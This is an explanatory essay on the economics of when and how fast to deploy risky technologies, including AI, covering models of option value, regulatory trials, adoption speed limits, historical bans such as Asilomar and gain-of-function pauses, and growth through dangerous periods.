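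*The A.I. Dilemma*, a 2024 paper by the economist Jones, addresses a related question. As Bostrom describes it, a planner wants to maximise total welfare and can use AI to speed up economic growth, but each year of use carries the same risk of extinction. The planner chooses when to stop using AI rather than when to start. The best time to stop depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer.

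A simplified version of the problem shows why. Suppose AI makes incomes grow at a continuous rate of 10 per cent a year but carries a 1 per cent chance of extinction each year. A year of life at today's income is worth 6 units, and a 1 per cent rise from that income adds about 0.01 units. The planner chooses when to stop the AI to maximise the expected value of each later year of life.

If an extra dollar is worth a tenth as much to someone ten times as rich, every doubling of income adds the same amount to welfare. The planner should then run the AI for 40 years, which would make people about 55 times as rich and carry a total extinction risk of about 33 per cent. If the extra dollar is worth only a hundredth as much to that person, no amount of wealth can add more than 1 unit of welfare to the original 6. With the same technology, the planner should then stop after about four and a half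 years, when the total risk is about 4 per cent.

Bostrom reports that the tolerable risk in Jones's model becomes much greater if AI also lowers death rates. Wealth improves the years people already have, but each further purchase, such as a second car or a larger house, adds less. A cure for a fatal disease gives them more years, and each new year can be as good as the last. The promise of a much longer life is therefore a stronger reason to accept a risk of extinction, especially for those who expect to die soon, than the promise of greater wealth, which is a fairly weak reason, at least for people who are already comfortable.

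## Deciding how far to deploy while the hazards are still unknown

The timing rule needs an estimate of the risk at launch and of how quickly safety work lowers it, but for many new technologies, nobody knows whether a serious hazard exists. People will find out only as time passes or as they use the technology, so they have to decide how much to deploy at each stage and how to respond to the evidence.

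### The value of being able to stop

Suppose people can use a technology for two periods. In each period, full deployment brings 10 units of benefit, but there is a 20 per cent chance that the technology is hazardous and also does 40 units of harm each period. The expected gain is 2 units a period, or 4 in total, so someone who expected to learn nothing more about the hazard would deploy at once.

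Now suppose everyone will know by the second period whether the hazard exists. If people can't undo deployment, deploying now is still worth only 4 units, because they would learn about the hazard too late to avoid it. Waiting is worth 8, because people then deploy only if the technology is safe, which gives them an 80 per cent chance of 10 units.

*Option value* is the gain from keeping a choice open until more is known. Committing today to deploy in the second period would be worth 2 units, and keeping that choice open is worth 8, so the option value is 6. Irreversible deployment today gives up that 6 to gain 2 from using the technology in the first period. If people could undo deployment, they could use the technology now and still keep the option, so deploying now would be worth 10.

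People may also learn about the hazard only by using the technology. The set-up here follows Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, where the chance of discovering a real hazard in the first period equals the share of full deployment. The same technology then has these values:

| How people learn | Can they undo deployment? | Wait one period | Deploy fully now | Best first step |
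|---|---|---|---|---|
| By waiting | Yes | 8 | 10 | Deploy fully |
| By waiting | No | 8 | 4 | Wait |
| By doing | Yes | 2 | 10 | Deploy fully |
| By doing | No | 2 | 4 | Deploy two-thirds, worth 4.7 |

In the bottom row, deploying two-thirds gives a good chance of discovering the hazard and keeps the other third out of danger if people discover it. A more informative trial would be far better. If deploying 1 per cent revealed any hazard, the technology would be worth almost 8 units, even though nobody could undo the trial.

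### When time alone reveals the hazard

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) study a technology that can spread through many sectors of the economy and makes output grow faster, but may also lead to a disaster. If one happens, some of the sectors using the technology will be unable to switch back and will do damage from then on. People can learn whether a disaster is coming only by waiting, and each year without one makes them more confident that none is.

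Suppose the two technologies are equally productive at first. Let *O* and *N* be a sector's output with the old and new technology, *p* the current chance that a disaster lies ahead, *a* its yearly rate of arrival if so, and *q* the chance that the sector could not switch back. Damage is *D* times *N*, the discount rate is *i*, and the two technologies grow at rates *gO* and *gN*. A sector should adopt the new technology when

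*N* − *O* > *p* × *a* × *q* × [*O* / (*i* − *gO*) + (*D* − 1) × *N* / (*i* − *gN*)]

The left side is the immediate gain, and the right side is the yearly expected loss from being unable to switch back. That loss includes the old output the sector would lose and the damage it would do beyond its new output. Sectors where a disaster would do less damage should therefore adopt the technology first.

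In the working-paper version, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) assume a 20 per cent chance that a disaster is coming, an average arrival time of 20 years if it is, and a 50 per cent chance that a sector cannot switch back. Damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. The old technology grows by 2 per cent a year and the discount rate is 4 per cent. The chance that a disaster is still coming falls to about 8 per cent after 20 years without one, and to about 3 per cent after 40.

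They find that full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6 per cent a year, and almost 60 if it grows by 3.8 per cent. Applying their rule to earlier stages and to a growth rate in between gives:

| Growth of the new technology | First sector adopts | Half have adopted | All have adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6% a year | 18 years | 35 years | 43 years |
| 3.2% a year | 12 years | 33 years | 42 years |
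| 3.8% a year | 9 years | 48 years | 59 years |

Adoption should be gradual, typically accelerating as confidence grows. Surprisingly, a more productive technology can call for slower adoption, because the damage grows with the technology's output. Also, when the growth rate is only slightly below the discount rate, most of the benefits lie far in the future, so a short delay gives up little of their total value.

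The table shows the limits of this result. The fastest-growing technology should still start earliest, and raising growth from 2.6 to 3.2 per cent hardly changes the date of full adoption. The long delay appears when growth comes close to the 4 per cent discount rate. At 3.8 per cent growth, permanent damage that starts at 1 unit a year has a present value of 500 units, compared with about 71 at 2.6 per cent. If people could repair the damage after 20 years, those values would be about 20 and 17, and most of the reason for going slower with the more productive technology would disappear. The published abstract limits the result to damages that are large and proportional to productivity.

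Unregulated firms will usually adopt a new technology too quickly, because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt it in the wrong order, with dangerous sectors going before safer ones. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI-generated disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms. Taxing every sector at the same rate slows adoption in all of them but doesn't correct the order. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore consider keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until a set date, while firms in other sectors decide for themselves when to adopt it.

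They assume that people would learn just as much about the technology if nobody used it, though they acknowledge that early adoption might help people learn.

### When people learn by using the technology

Gans shows how much depends on that assumption. If people learn by doing and can undo deployment, it can be right to deploy a technology that they expect to do more harm than good at first. In the two-period example, a 30 per cent chance of hazard gives full deployment an expected loss of 2 units a period. But using the technology for one period shows whether it is safe, and there is a 70 per cent chance of gaining 10 units in the next. Deployment therefore has an expected value of 5 units over the two periods.

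On these numbers, the technology is worth trying if the chance of hazard is below 40 per cent. If people learn nothing, the chance must be below 25 per cent. The 40 per cent figure follows from Gans's payoff formula, although the cut-off printed in his January 2024 draft would give 67 per cent.

Irreversibility weakens this argument but does not remove it. Someone who thinks the technology is probably worthwhile should deploy less at first, which is why the best first step in the table is two-thirds. Someone slightly more pessimistic should still deploy some, although they would deploy none if they could not learn more. At a 26 per cent chance of hazard, the best first step is just under half. Above about 29 per cent, it is better not to start.

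Laboratory tests are usually a cheaper way to learn, but Gans thinks they work best where the technology behaves the same way in the laboratory and in use. That is often true of building materials and much less true of products that change how people behave. Generative AI, for instance, might discourage students at first and later give them better personal teaching, so a short test could lead a school to reject something useful. A social media algorithm could instead look harmless in a short test and then change public behaviour once everyone uses it.

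Preparing to reduce a harm can also make it less valuable to learn about the hazard early. If better safeguards cut the possible harm in the example from 40 units to 20, the value of knowing about the hazard before the second period falls from 6 units to 2. Gans therefore treats reducing harm and deploying quickly to learn about it as partial substitutes.

Like Collingridge's advice to proceed in small steps, fast deployment for learning is unsuitable where the first mistake might be permanent.

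### A trial before general release

Regulators and developers may disagree about a hazard. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) examines what a regulator should do when it cannot tell what the developer believes. The developer can release an AI system to everyone or try it on a limited group first. In the next period, it can release the system to everyone or withdraw it.

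In Guerreiro and colleagues' model, the chance that a trial produces useful information is (*n* / *K*)^*α*, where *n* is the number of users, *K* is the number of users that would make it certain, and *α* is between 0 and 1. If *K* is 10,000 and *α* is 0.5, then 100 users give a 10 per cent chance and 2,500 give a 50 per cent chance. The first users add the most to this chance, so a trial of some size is worthwhile in the model for any system too risky to release at once. The model leaves out any fixed cost of running a trial, which would make some trials not worthwhile.

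A seemingly simpler solution, making developers pay for any harm they cause, works if developers and regulators agree about the risk but can fail if developers expect less harm. Suppose each use brings 10 units of benefit, and the regulator expects 12 units of harm to other people while the developer expects only 6. The developer releases the system because it expects to keep 4 units after paying for the harm, but the regulator expects a net loss of 2.

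The regulator could instead charge in advance, using its own estimate of the harm. The trial would still be the wrong size, because an optimistic developer expects good results and so overvalues a large trial. To correct the charge for this, the regulator would need to know what the developer believes, but the developer can lower its bill by pretending to be pessimistic.

Guerreiro and colleagues therefore propose that the regulator directly choose between general release and a compulsory trial, and then, after a trial, between release and withdrawal. Financial regulators already use a similar approach. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority began letting firms test products on limited groups of customers in 2015, and more than 50 regulators have since done the same. Developers sometimes choose a trial themselves, as Anthropic did with its restricted release of Claude Mythos in April 2026.

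The proposal gives the best outcome according to the regulator's beliefs, which might be wrong. If the developer's optimism is justified, the regulator will hold back a good product. The model also assumes that withdrawing the product ends the harm, so its case for trials is much stronger for software that a company can switch off than for something that users can copy and keep.

### A limit on how fast deployment can grow

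Deployment often grows over many periods, and the developer may know more about the hazard than the regulator does. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, model this with both learning by waiting and learning by doing. In their model, a firm can raise the level of a technology or hold it steady, but never lower it. The firm knows at least as much as the regulator, and it is more willing to take risks than society is because it gains more from success or suffers less from harm.

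The regulator does not know what the firm has learned or exactly what it stands to gain. Koh and Sanguanmoo look for the policy with the best worst-case result across all these possibilities. That policy limits how much the technology can grow in each period, and the regulator revises the limit as evidence arrives. To set the limit, the regulator works out the growth path it would choose if it controlled the technology itself, and forbids the firm to exceed it.

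The firm might know nothing that the regulator doesn't, so no policy can guarantee a better result than the regulator's own plan. If the firm always goes as fast as the limit allows, it carries out that plan. If it goes slower, it must have a reason, such as worrying test results or a wish to keep its options open. Because the firm is more willing than society to take risks, any reason for it to slow down is an even stronger reason for society. Going slower than the limit therefore never makes the expected result worse than the regulator's plan.

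In the bottom row of the two-period table, the regulator would limit first-period deployment to two-thirds, then allow full deployment only if no hazard had appeared. If the firm knew no more than the regulator, this policy would be worth 4.7 units. If the firm already knew from private tests whether the technology was safe, and stood to lose from a hazard, it would deploy only a safe technology. The same limit would then be worth 13.3 units, compared with 16 without it. The regulator would give up those 2.7 units to protect against a firm that knew less about the hazard or was less concerned about it.

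Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that, when the technology can take only a finite number of levels, the limit is the only policy among those with the best guarantee that the regulator would never later want to abandon. A firm therefore can't gain by rushing ahead in the hope that the regulator will give in. The result also holds if waiting gives people time to reduce the harm, as in the timing rule.

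However, the guarantee allows for what the regulator doesn't know about the firm, but not for the regulator's mistakes about the hazard. If everyone badly underestimates the danger, both the regulator's plan and the limit will allow deployment to go too fast. The regulator also needs a level of deployment it can measure and enforce, such as the number of cars on the road. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to monitor them.

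### Letting test results set the date

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom also considers a developer that does not know how dangerous its system is. When the system is first built, its chance of causing a catastrophe is equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 per cent. Safety work then lowers the risk, quickly at first and more slowly later. Each time the risk has fallen by another fifth, the developer runs a test, which the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk.

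The average risk starts at 50 per cent, and safety work lowers it to 40 per cent by the first test. Bayes' rule, which combines earlier beliefs with new evidence, then gives a risk of 24 per cent if the system passes and 64 per cent if it fails. Safety work alone would lower the average to 32 per cent by the second test. After that test, the estimated risk is 13 per cent for a system that has passed both tests and 56 per cent for one that has failed both.

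Because no single launch date suits both systems, the best plan in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* is a policy for whether to launch or keep working given each possible set of test results. The launch comes sooner if a system keeps passing tests and later if it keeps failing them. For most settings, the expected delay is short but greater than zero, because safety improves quickly and tests are frequent early on.

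These tests are better at identifying a terrible system than at distinguishing a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent risk. Their results are also independent of each other for any given level of true risk. Real tests may all miss the same hazards, in which case passing ten might be little better than passing one. Bostrom adds that testing helps only if the people in charge are willing and able to change their decision in response to the results.

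### Self-driving cars

Self-driving cars are unusually well suited to learning by doing. Ordinary crashes are quick to notice, each one harms a limited number of people, and an operator can take its cars off the road the same day. Human drivers also continue to kill people while deployment is delayed. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* reports that Rosekind, then head of the US road safety agency, used the previous year's 35,200 road deaths to argue against waiting for perfection.

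In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND compared two policies: allowing self-driving cars on sale when they were 10 per cent safer than the average human driver, or waiting until they were 75 or 90 per cent safer. In the long term, waiting did not reduce deaths under any of the conditions they tried, and in some cases it led to more than half a million additional deaths. In the shorter term, the early policy saved more lives in nearly all conditions, according to a passage quoted in Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*.

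These figures were projections, made when there was little driverless traffic to study. The 10 per cent safety advantage can't explain the largest of them. At 35,200 deaths a year, about 1.06 million people would die over thirty years. Cars that stayed 10 per cent safer would save at most about 106,000 of them, even if they did all the driving from the first day. Most of the half a million lives saved must come from cars continuing to improve and replacing human drivers sooner. The case for early deployment therefore depends heavily on how much early use speeds up those gains. Early crashes could turn the public against the cars and delay their adoption.

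There is now direct evidence from Waymo's driverless taxis. The peer-reviewed study *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) covered 56.7 million miles. According to ScienceBlog's *Waymo Study Shows 96% Crash Reduction at Intersections*, it found 96 per cent fewer injury-reported crashes at intersections than human drivers would have had. eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good* gives the reduction in suspected serious injuries as 85 per cent.

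The evidence for 2026 is larger, but it comes from Waymo and is not peer-reviewed. EVwire reports Waymo's claim that by March 2026 its cars had driven more than 220 million miles without a human driver, with 94 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had. That is 45 fewer crashes, which implies about 3 instead of about 48. Because 3 is such a small number, the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 82 to 99 per cent, though even 82 per cent would be a very large improvement.

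A fair comparison between Waymo's cars and human drivers has to match the places where they drive, because on the benchmarks Waymo uses, human drivers have 0.39 serious crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 0.10 in Phoenix. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, also finds a lower crash rate for Waymo in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, but it points out that companies have to report crashes and not the miles they drive. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, but other companies may not, and without it nobody can work out a crash rate.

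This record is good evidence that Waymo's cars are much safer than human drivers on the roads they use. It does not show that Kalra and Groves were right about deploying at 10 per cent. If the reduction in deaths is similar to the reduction in serious injuries, these cars would already meet the 75 per cent standard and perhaps the 90 per cent one. Nobody has tested what would happen if millions of people bought cars only slightly safer than human drivers.

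There is also much less evidence on deaths than on injuries. The United States has a little over one road death for every 100 million miles driven, so human drivers might cause only two or three deaths in 220 million miles. If the rate were exactly one per 100 million, a fleet would need to drive about 300 million miles without a death to show with 95 per cent confidence that it was safer. Even that record would be little help in estimating the risk from a faulty software update that reached every car on the same night.

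### When a small trial cannot reveal the hazard

A trial can be too small to detect a rare harm. After *n* people have used a product without harm, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3 / *n*. If 3,000 people use it safely, a rate of 1 in 1,000 is still possible, and releasing it to 100 million people could then harm 100,000. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 people. A larger trial or continued monitoring after release, as with new medicines, can find such harms, but only after some people have suffered them.

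Adding more users won't reveal a delayed harm sooner. If an injury takes five years to appear, a two-year trial will miss it whether it has a hundred participants or a million. Guerreiro and colleagues allow early harm to differ from later harm, but assume that the differences average out to zero. A product that looks safe for years and then injures people breaks that assumption. Koh and Sanguanmoo's model allows for side effects that become visible only after enough time has passed.

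Limiting growth reduces the number of people exposed before a harm is discovered, even though it does not make the discovery come sooner. If the number of users doubles each year and the harm takes five years to appear, 32 times as many people will have been exposed by the time the first users fall ill. If the number grows by 20 per cent a year, about two and a half times as many will have been.

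With a *self-spreading* harm, even a small trial can be dangerous. Halving the number of self-driving cars in a trial roughly halves the injuries they could cause, but releasing half as many mirror bacteria into a field might make almost no difference, because the survivors could multiply. Suppose that, however few organisms researchers release, an outdoor trial has a 1 per cent chance of starting an irreversible spread that would do 10,000 units of harm. The expected harm is 100 units, so the information from the trial would have to be worth more than that to justify running it.

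A self-limiting gene drive would make such a trial much safer but less informative, because the trial would reveal little about what an unlimited drive would do on the other side of a continent.

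## Choosing what to slow and what to speed, and making the order hold

Once people know which safeguard a technology needs, they can try to have it ready in time by delaying the hazard, speeding up the safeguard, or changing the pace of technology as a whole. In the example below, a hazard arrives in year 10 and a complete safeguard in year 20, and each unprotected year carries a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe.

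| What people change | Hazard arrives | Safeguard arrives | Unprotected years | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Year 10 | Year 20 | 10 | 9.6% |
| Hazard comes 5 years later | Year 15 | Year 20 | 5 | 4.9% |
| Safeguard comes 5 years sooner | Year 10 | Year 15 | 5 | 4.9% |
| Everything goes twice as fast | Year 5 | Year 10 | 5 | 4.9% |
| Everything comes 5 years sooner | Year 5 | Year 15 | 10 | 9.6% |
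| Everything goes half as fast | Year 20 | Year 40 | 20 | 18.2% |

Delaying the hazard and speeding up the safeguard reduce the risk equally here, but the delay gives up five years of the technology's benefits and needs the cooperation of everyone who could build it. Speeding up the safeguard costs research money and may fail, but only one team has to succeed. Doubling the pace of everything reduces the risk just as much, because it halves the interval between the two inventions. Bringing every date forward by five years doesn't change the risk, because the interval stays the same.

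### Bans that held and bans that failed

Sandberg compares attempts to stop or restrict technologies, and the record is mixed. In the 1990s the US government tried to limit the spread of strong encryption through export controls, but code crosses borders too easily for these to work. Drugs are still widely produced and used after decades of prohibition. The bans on chemical weapons and blinding lasers have worked better. The laser ban, a 1995 United Nations protocol, was unusual because governments agreed to it before anyone had used the weapon in battle.

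From such cases he concludes that a ban is more likely to work under three conditions. The technology needs large, expensive and visible infrastructure, or its use is obvious; few people want it; and there is a single point of decision and enforcement. Encryption meets none of these conditions. Nuclear weapons partly meet the first, because governments can restrict materials and key components even though the basic science is public.

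People can sometimes create a point of enforcement where none exists. A 2006 US law stopped American banks and card companies from processing payments to gambling sites, though it did not outlaw online gambling itself. Some gamblers got around it, but a large market aimed at Americans never developed.

Some of the successes are weaker evidence than they look. Most countries banned human reproductive cloning, but Sandberg thinks the bans held because demand was very low. A 1977 treaty forbids military weather modification, which has never worked well enough to be very tempting. Neither case shows that a ban could hold against people who badly wanted the technology. Nuclear weapons are a better test, and in that case Sandberg credits political pressure more than law.

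A ban can also stop researchers more than the people it is aimed at. Drug prohibition drastically reduced scientific research on the banned drugs, while criminals went on inventing new substances and ways to make them. Researchers usually work in the open and need grants, so they obey. If those researchers would have built the safeguard, the ban may delay the safeguard more than the hazard.

None of the bans in Sandberg's survey was completely effective, which he finds discouraging if some future technology could end the world. But a ban meant to make the safeguard come first only has to last until the safeguard is ready. If the ban has a 10 per cent chance of failing each year and the safeguard takes five years, it has a 59 per cent chance of lasting long enough. If the yearly chance of failure is 3 per cent, that rises to 86 per cent.

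In 1955 the mathematician John von Neumann argued that useful and harmful techniques lie too close together for anyone to separate them, and that secrecy works for perhaps five years. Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, replies that a few years could be quite valuable if AI is about to transform society and might bring defences.

### Asilomar and gain-of-function research

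In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and a group of colleagues publicly asked scientists to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genes from different organisms. They feared that altered bacteria might escape and spread cancer genes or antibiotic resistance. The voluntary pause lasted until February 1975, when about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California.

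They replaced the pause with a scale of precautions. The riskier an experiment looked, the stronger its containment had to be, and a few kinds of experiment still had to wait. One form of containment was a strain of bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. Nobody had a suitable strain in 1975, so some experiments could not begin until researchers developed one. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) approved one in 1976, the year it turned the Asilomar recommendations into guidelines for research it funded. It began relaxing the guidelines at the end of the decade, after further work had revealed no unusual danger.

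The drawbacks of waiting seem to have been modest. By 1978 researchers had made human insulin in bacteria, and it went on sale in 1982. It is much less clear whether the restrictions prevented any harm. No known epidemic has come from recombinant DNA, but that would also be true if the danger had always been slight.

Asilomar doesn't fit Sandberg's conditions neatly, because many scientists badly wanted to do these experiments. They could accept the restrictions partly because most of the work could go ahead under containment. It also helped that relatively few laboratories had the skills and that many of them depended on the same funder.

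Gain-of-function research has been harder to settle. In 2011 news spread that two teams had made H5N1 bird flu able to pass between ferrets through the air. Influenza researchers then paused such work voluntarily for about a year. In October 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories, the White House paused new funding for research likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or better at spreading through the air between mammals. NIH halted about twenty projects and later let roughly half of them resume.

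The pause ended after three years, in December 2017, when the government adopted a procedure for reviewing proposals to enhance potential pandemic pathogens. This procedure was an institutional safeguard, but there was still no universal influenza vaccine, the sort of technical safeguard that Sandberg would like to speed up.

A policy issued in May 2024 widened the oversight. A year later an executive order suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until a new policy was ready, and the policy of July 2026 made the funding ban general. In twelve years the government had gone from a pause to case-by-case review and then to a prohibition. The prohibition covers only federal money, and the American experience with embryo research suggests that this leaves out a lot. Since 1996 Congress has barred federal funding for research that creates or destroys human embryos, and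 private donors and several states have paid for such work instead.

Experience can also settle the argument more easily for recombinant bacteria than for gain-of-function research. Scientists could learn much about recombinant bacteria by studying weakened ones. Ten years of gain-of-function research without an outbreak would be little evidence against a yearly risk of 1 in 1,000, and that risk could be unacceptable if an outbreak might kill millions.

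### Making solar power cheap

The Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme are the usual examples of accelerating a technology, and Sandberg thinks each probably saved a decade or more. But he considers them bad examples, because national rivalry drove them and they took a noticeable share of a superpower's budget. Solar power is a more useful precedent. Its supporters wanted a substitute for fossil fuels, at first because they worried the fuels would run out and later because of pollution and climate change.

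The price of solar modules has fallen by about 20 per cent with every doubling of cumulative shipments. If *P* is the current price and cumulative shipments grow *n*-fold, the new price is *P* × *n*^−0.32. Ten doublings, or about a thousandfold increase, cut the price by 89 per cent. If cumulative shipments grow by 30 per cent a year, the price halves roughly every eight years.

This pattern means governments can speed up a technology by buying it before it is worth its price. Suppose a substitute costs 100 a unit and competes with something that costs 40. If its cost follows the solar curve, it becomes competitive once total output has grown about 17-fold. If buyers pay 40 a unit and a government pays the rest, the subsidy comes to about a quarter of total spending up to that point, and no subsidy is needed afterward.

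Several governments did this in turn, without a common plan. The United States paid for research and bought early panels after the oil crisis of 1973. Japan subsidised rooftop systems from 1994. A German law of 2000 guaranteed producers of solar electricity a fixed price for twenty years, which created a market large enough to justify big factories. Chinese manufacturers built many of these factories with help from local governments and state banks, and China later subsidised demand at home.

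The curve doesn't prove that the subsidies caused the whole fall in price. Cheaper panels also sell better, so price and output influence each other, and some improvements came from research that would have happened anyway. Solar power arrived too late to prevent a great deal of warming, but it shows that governments can make a substitute available sooner by buying it steadily for decades, without a wartime emergency.

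Speeding up a safeguard is harder when nobody wants to buy it. Solar panels produce electricity, so people buy them once they are cheap. But most customers wouldn't pay for DNA screening, so it will need a rule requiring it, however cheap it becomes. Sandberg expects public money to achieve the most in simple or neglected fields, where the first studies add the most knowledge, and he considers unglamorous work a good sign.

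### Whether faster science favours defence

To delay a hazard or fund its safeguard, people must know which technologies are hazards and which are safeguards, but they don't need to know this to change the pace of all technology. Clancy asks whether faster science would be good on balance if science will soon let small groups engineer deadly viruses. Part of his answer is a simple model in which faster science helps defenders more than attackers.

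In the model, the stock of technological capabilities grows at a rate *g* each year. Large organisations such as governments can use new capabilities at once, while small groups have to wait *T* years until they become cheap. A share *s* of capabilities is useful for defence and a share *o* for attack. If only small groups attack, then

defensive capabilities / offensive capabilities = *s* × (1 + *g*)^*T* / *o*

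The faster science advances, the further ahead a government gets during those *T* years. If *s* and *o* are equal and the lag is 20 years, increasing growth from 2 to 3 per cent raises the ratio from 1.49 to 1.81. Clancy also considers AI that gives small groups a fraction *x* of the capabilities they would otherwise wait for. The ratio then becomes *s* / (*o* × [(1 − *x*) / (1 + *g*)^*T* + *x*]). His printed formula has 1 in place of the final *x*, which doesn't follow from his definitions.

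The table gives the ratio under several assumptions, again with *s* equal to *o*.

| Assumption | Growth of 1% | Growth of 2% | Growth of 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small groups wait 20 years | 1.22 | 1.49 | 1.81 |
| AI gives them half the newest capabilities | 1.10 | 1.20 | 1.29 |
| The wait shrinks in proportion as science speeds up | 1.49 | 1.49 | 1.48 |
| Large states also attack | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

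The advantage from faster science disappears if faster science also spreads more quickly, or if the attacker is a government. If the lag shrinks by a larger factor than science speeds up, faster science favours the attacker. The ratio also only counts capabilities. A country with twice as many defences as its enemies have weapons can still lose millions of people to the one virus it can't stop, and faster science brings that virus sooner.

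Clancy's main calculation weighs the benefits of a year of science against the extra year of danger it causes by bringing the dangerous period forward. The year of science raises later incomes by about 0.25 per cent and lengthens lives. If engineered pandemics could kill many people without ending civilisation, he finds faster science worthwhile as long as they add less than about 0.13 to 0.15 percentage points to everyone's yearly risk of death. He takes his forecasts from a 2022 tournament. Those of generalists with good forecasting records imply an increase of about 0.002 points, and those of specialists about 0.04, both well below the limit.

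The possibility of extinction can reverse the answer. The specialists' forecasts imply a yearly extinction risk of about 0.023 per cent. At that level of risk, slowing science is better if humanity's future beyond the present era is worth more than about 95 to 470 years of the world's current welfare, and many people would say it is. The generalists' forecasts imply a risk about 140 times lower, which raises the threshold to about 19,000 to 91,000 years.

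Clancy prefers the generalists' forecasts, partly because the forecasters who best predicted other people's answers tended to give lower estimates of the risk. He puts the chance that faster science is not worth the extinction risk at about 6 per cent. He grants that the losses in that 6 per cent of cases could still outweigh the gains in the rest. Only 14 biosecurity specialists took part, so neither figure is firm.

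The advantage to defenders does little to change this result. Clancy calculates that a year's acceleration would have to permanently lower the yearly extinction risk by about 2 per cent to make up for the extra dangerous year, but he estimates that a year of science lowers ordinary risks of death by only about 0.26 per cent. Two other assumptions matter far more. If the dangerous discoveries have already been published, slowing science can't delay the danger and only loses the benefits. And if faster science also ends the dangerous period sooner, it may not add a dangerous year.

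### Growing through a dangerous period

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, develop the argument about ending the dangerous period sooner. They criticise earlier models for treating a world without growth as perfectly safe. If dangerous technologies already exist, stopping growth means living with them indefinitely.

In the simplest case, the yearly danger depends only on the level of technology. If *δ*(*A*) is the yearly hazard at level *A* and *v* is the speed at which technology advances, the cumulative hazard is the sum of *δ*(*A*) / *v* over all the levels passed through, and the chance of survival is exp(−cumulative hazard). Doubling the speed halves the time spent at every level, which halves the cumulative hazard. For example, a dangerous stretch that takes fifty years to cross at 1 per cent a year carries a risk of 39 per cent. At double the speed,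 the risk is 22 per cent. Moving faster lowers the total risk even though it makes the next few years more dangerous, because the worst levels arrive sooner.

Their other mechanism is wealth. As people get richer, they value extra consumption less and survival more, so they are willing to spend more on safety. Risk may then rise before it falls, as pollution has in some countries, a pattern economists call a *Kuznets curve*. Faster growth makes the richer, safer period arrive sooner. In the 2024 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner write that acceleration typically raises the risk only if policy fails badly enough or if acceleration is itself dangerous.

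Acceleration could itself be dangerous if new experiments carry their own risks. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) quotes a passage of the paper explaining that bringing a fixed set of experiments forward leaves their total risk unchanged, but that faster growth increases it if the hazard rises more than in proportion to the rate of experimentation. This would happen in the fifty-year example if experiments added a hazard of 0.2 per cent a year that quadrupled whenever the pace doubled.

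| Pace | Hazard from existing technology | Hazard from experiments | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 1.00 | 0.05 | 65% |
| Normal | 0.50 | 0.10 | 45% |
| 2.2 times normal | 0.22 | 0.22 | 36% |
| 5 times normal | 0.10 | 0.50 | 45% |
| 10 times normal | 0.05 | 1.00 | 65% |

The safest pace of growth here is a little over twice the normal one, and growing at ten times the normal pace is as bad as growing at half of it. This agrees with Trammell and Aschenbrenner's conclusion that the safest growth rate is typically positive and may be high. But the safest pace depends heavily on how steeply the experimental hazard rises, which nobody has measured.

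The paper's argument is about slowing everything, safeguards included. Delaying one dangerous technology while work on its safeguard continues shortens the unprotected period, as in the second row of the first table. 2PM, a business publication, therefore reads the paper too broadly when it takes it as an argument against technological pauses in general.

The conclusion also depends on the world eventually becoming safer. If the hazard never falls, faster growth only brings the worst level sooner. Aschenbrenner warned in an earlier version that catastrophe may be unavoidable if danger grows strongly with the size of the economy and returns to research shrink rapidly. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) considers AI that makes consumption grow faster while the risk of extinction rises with consumption. As in Jones's model, the planner tolerates very little risk if the value of extra consumption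 falls quickly, however fast consumption grows.

A commenter in the discussion *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* suggests that stagnation might be better if danger is low today and the peak ahead is high. Whether it is better depends on how far ahead people look. At a hazard of 0.01 per cent a year, stagnation would take 5,000 years to accumulate as much hazard as the fifty-year crossing. Anyone concerned with the next few centuries could reasonably prefer stagnation, if it were possible.

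The philosopher David Thorstad questions the link between wealth and safety. According to *Summary*, an account of his paper *High Risk, Low Reward*, he objects that the 2020 model treats consumption as the source of danger, when technology more plausibly causes the most worrying risks. The objection weakens the case for a Kuznets curve but does not affect the argument about time spent at each level. A commenter in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* points out that fear of conquest can make a country take terrible risks no matter how rich it is.

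### When rivals deploy before they know how

Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe study that fear in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which models two states racing for a technology that could harm both. Each state learns more over time and can either wait or deploy what it has. A more capable version is more likely to win the race but also more likely to cause a shared disaster. In the model, *enmity* is how bad a state thinks it would be if its rival won.

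A simplified version shows why enmity matters. The laggard, the state that is behind, will lose if it waits. If it deploys a crude version now, it has a 20 per cent chance of winning, a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster and a 70 per cent chance of losing anyway. Suppose a disaster would do it 100 units of harm. If losing to the rival would do 20 units, waiting leads to 20 units of harm and deploying to 24 on average, so the laggard waits. If losing would do 60 units, waiting leads to 60 and deploying to 52 on average, so it deploys.

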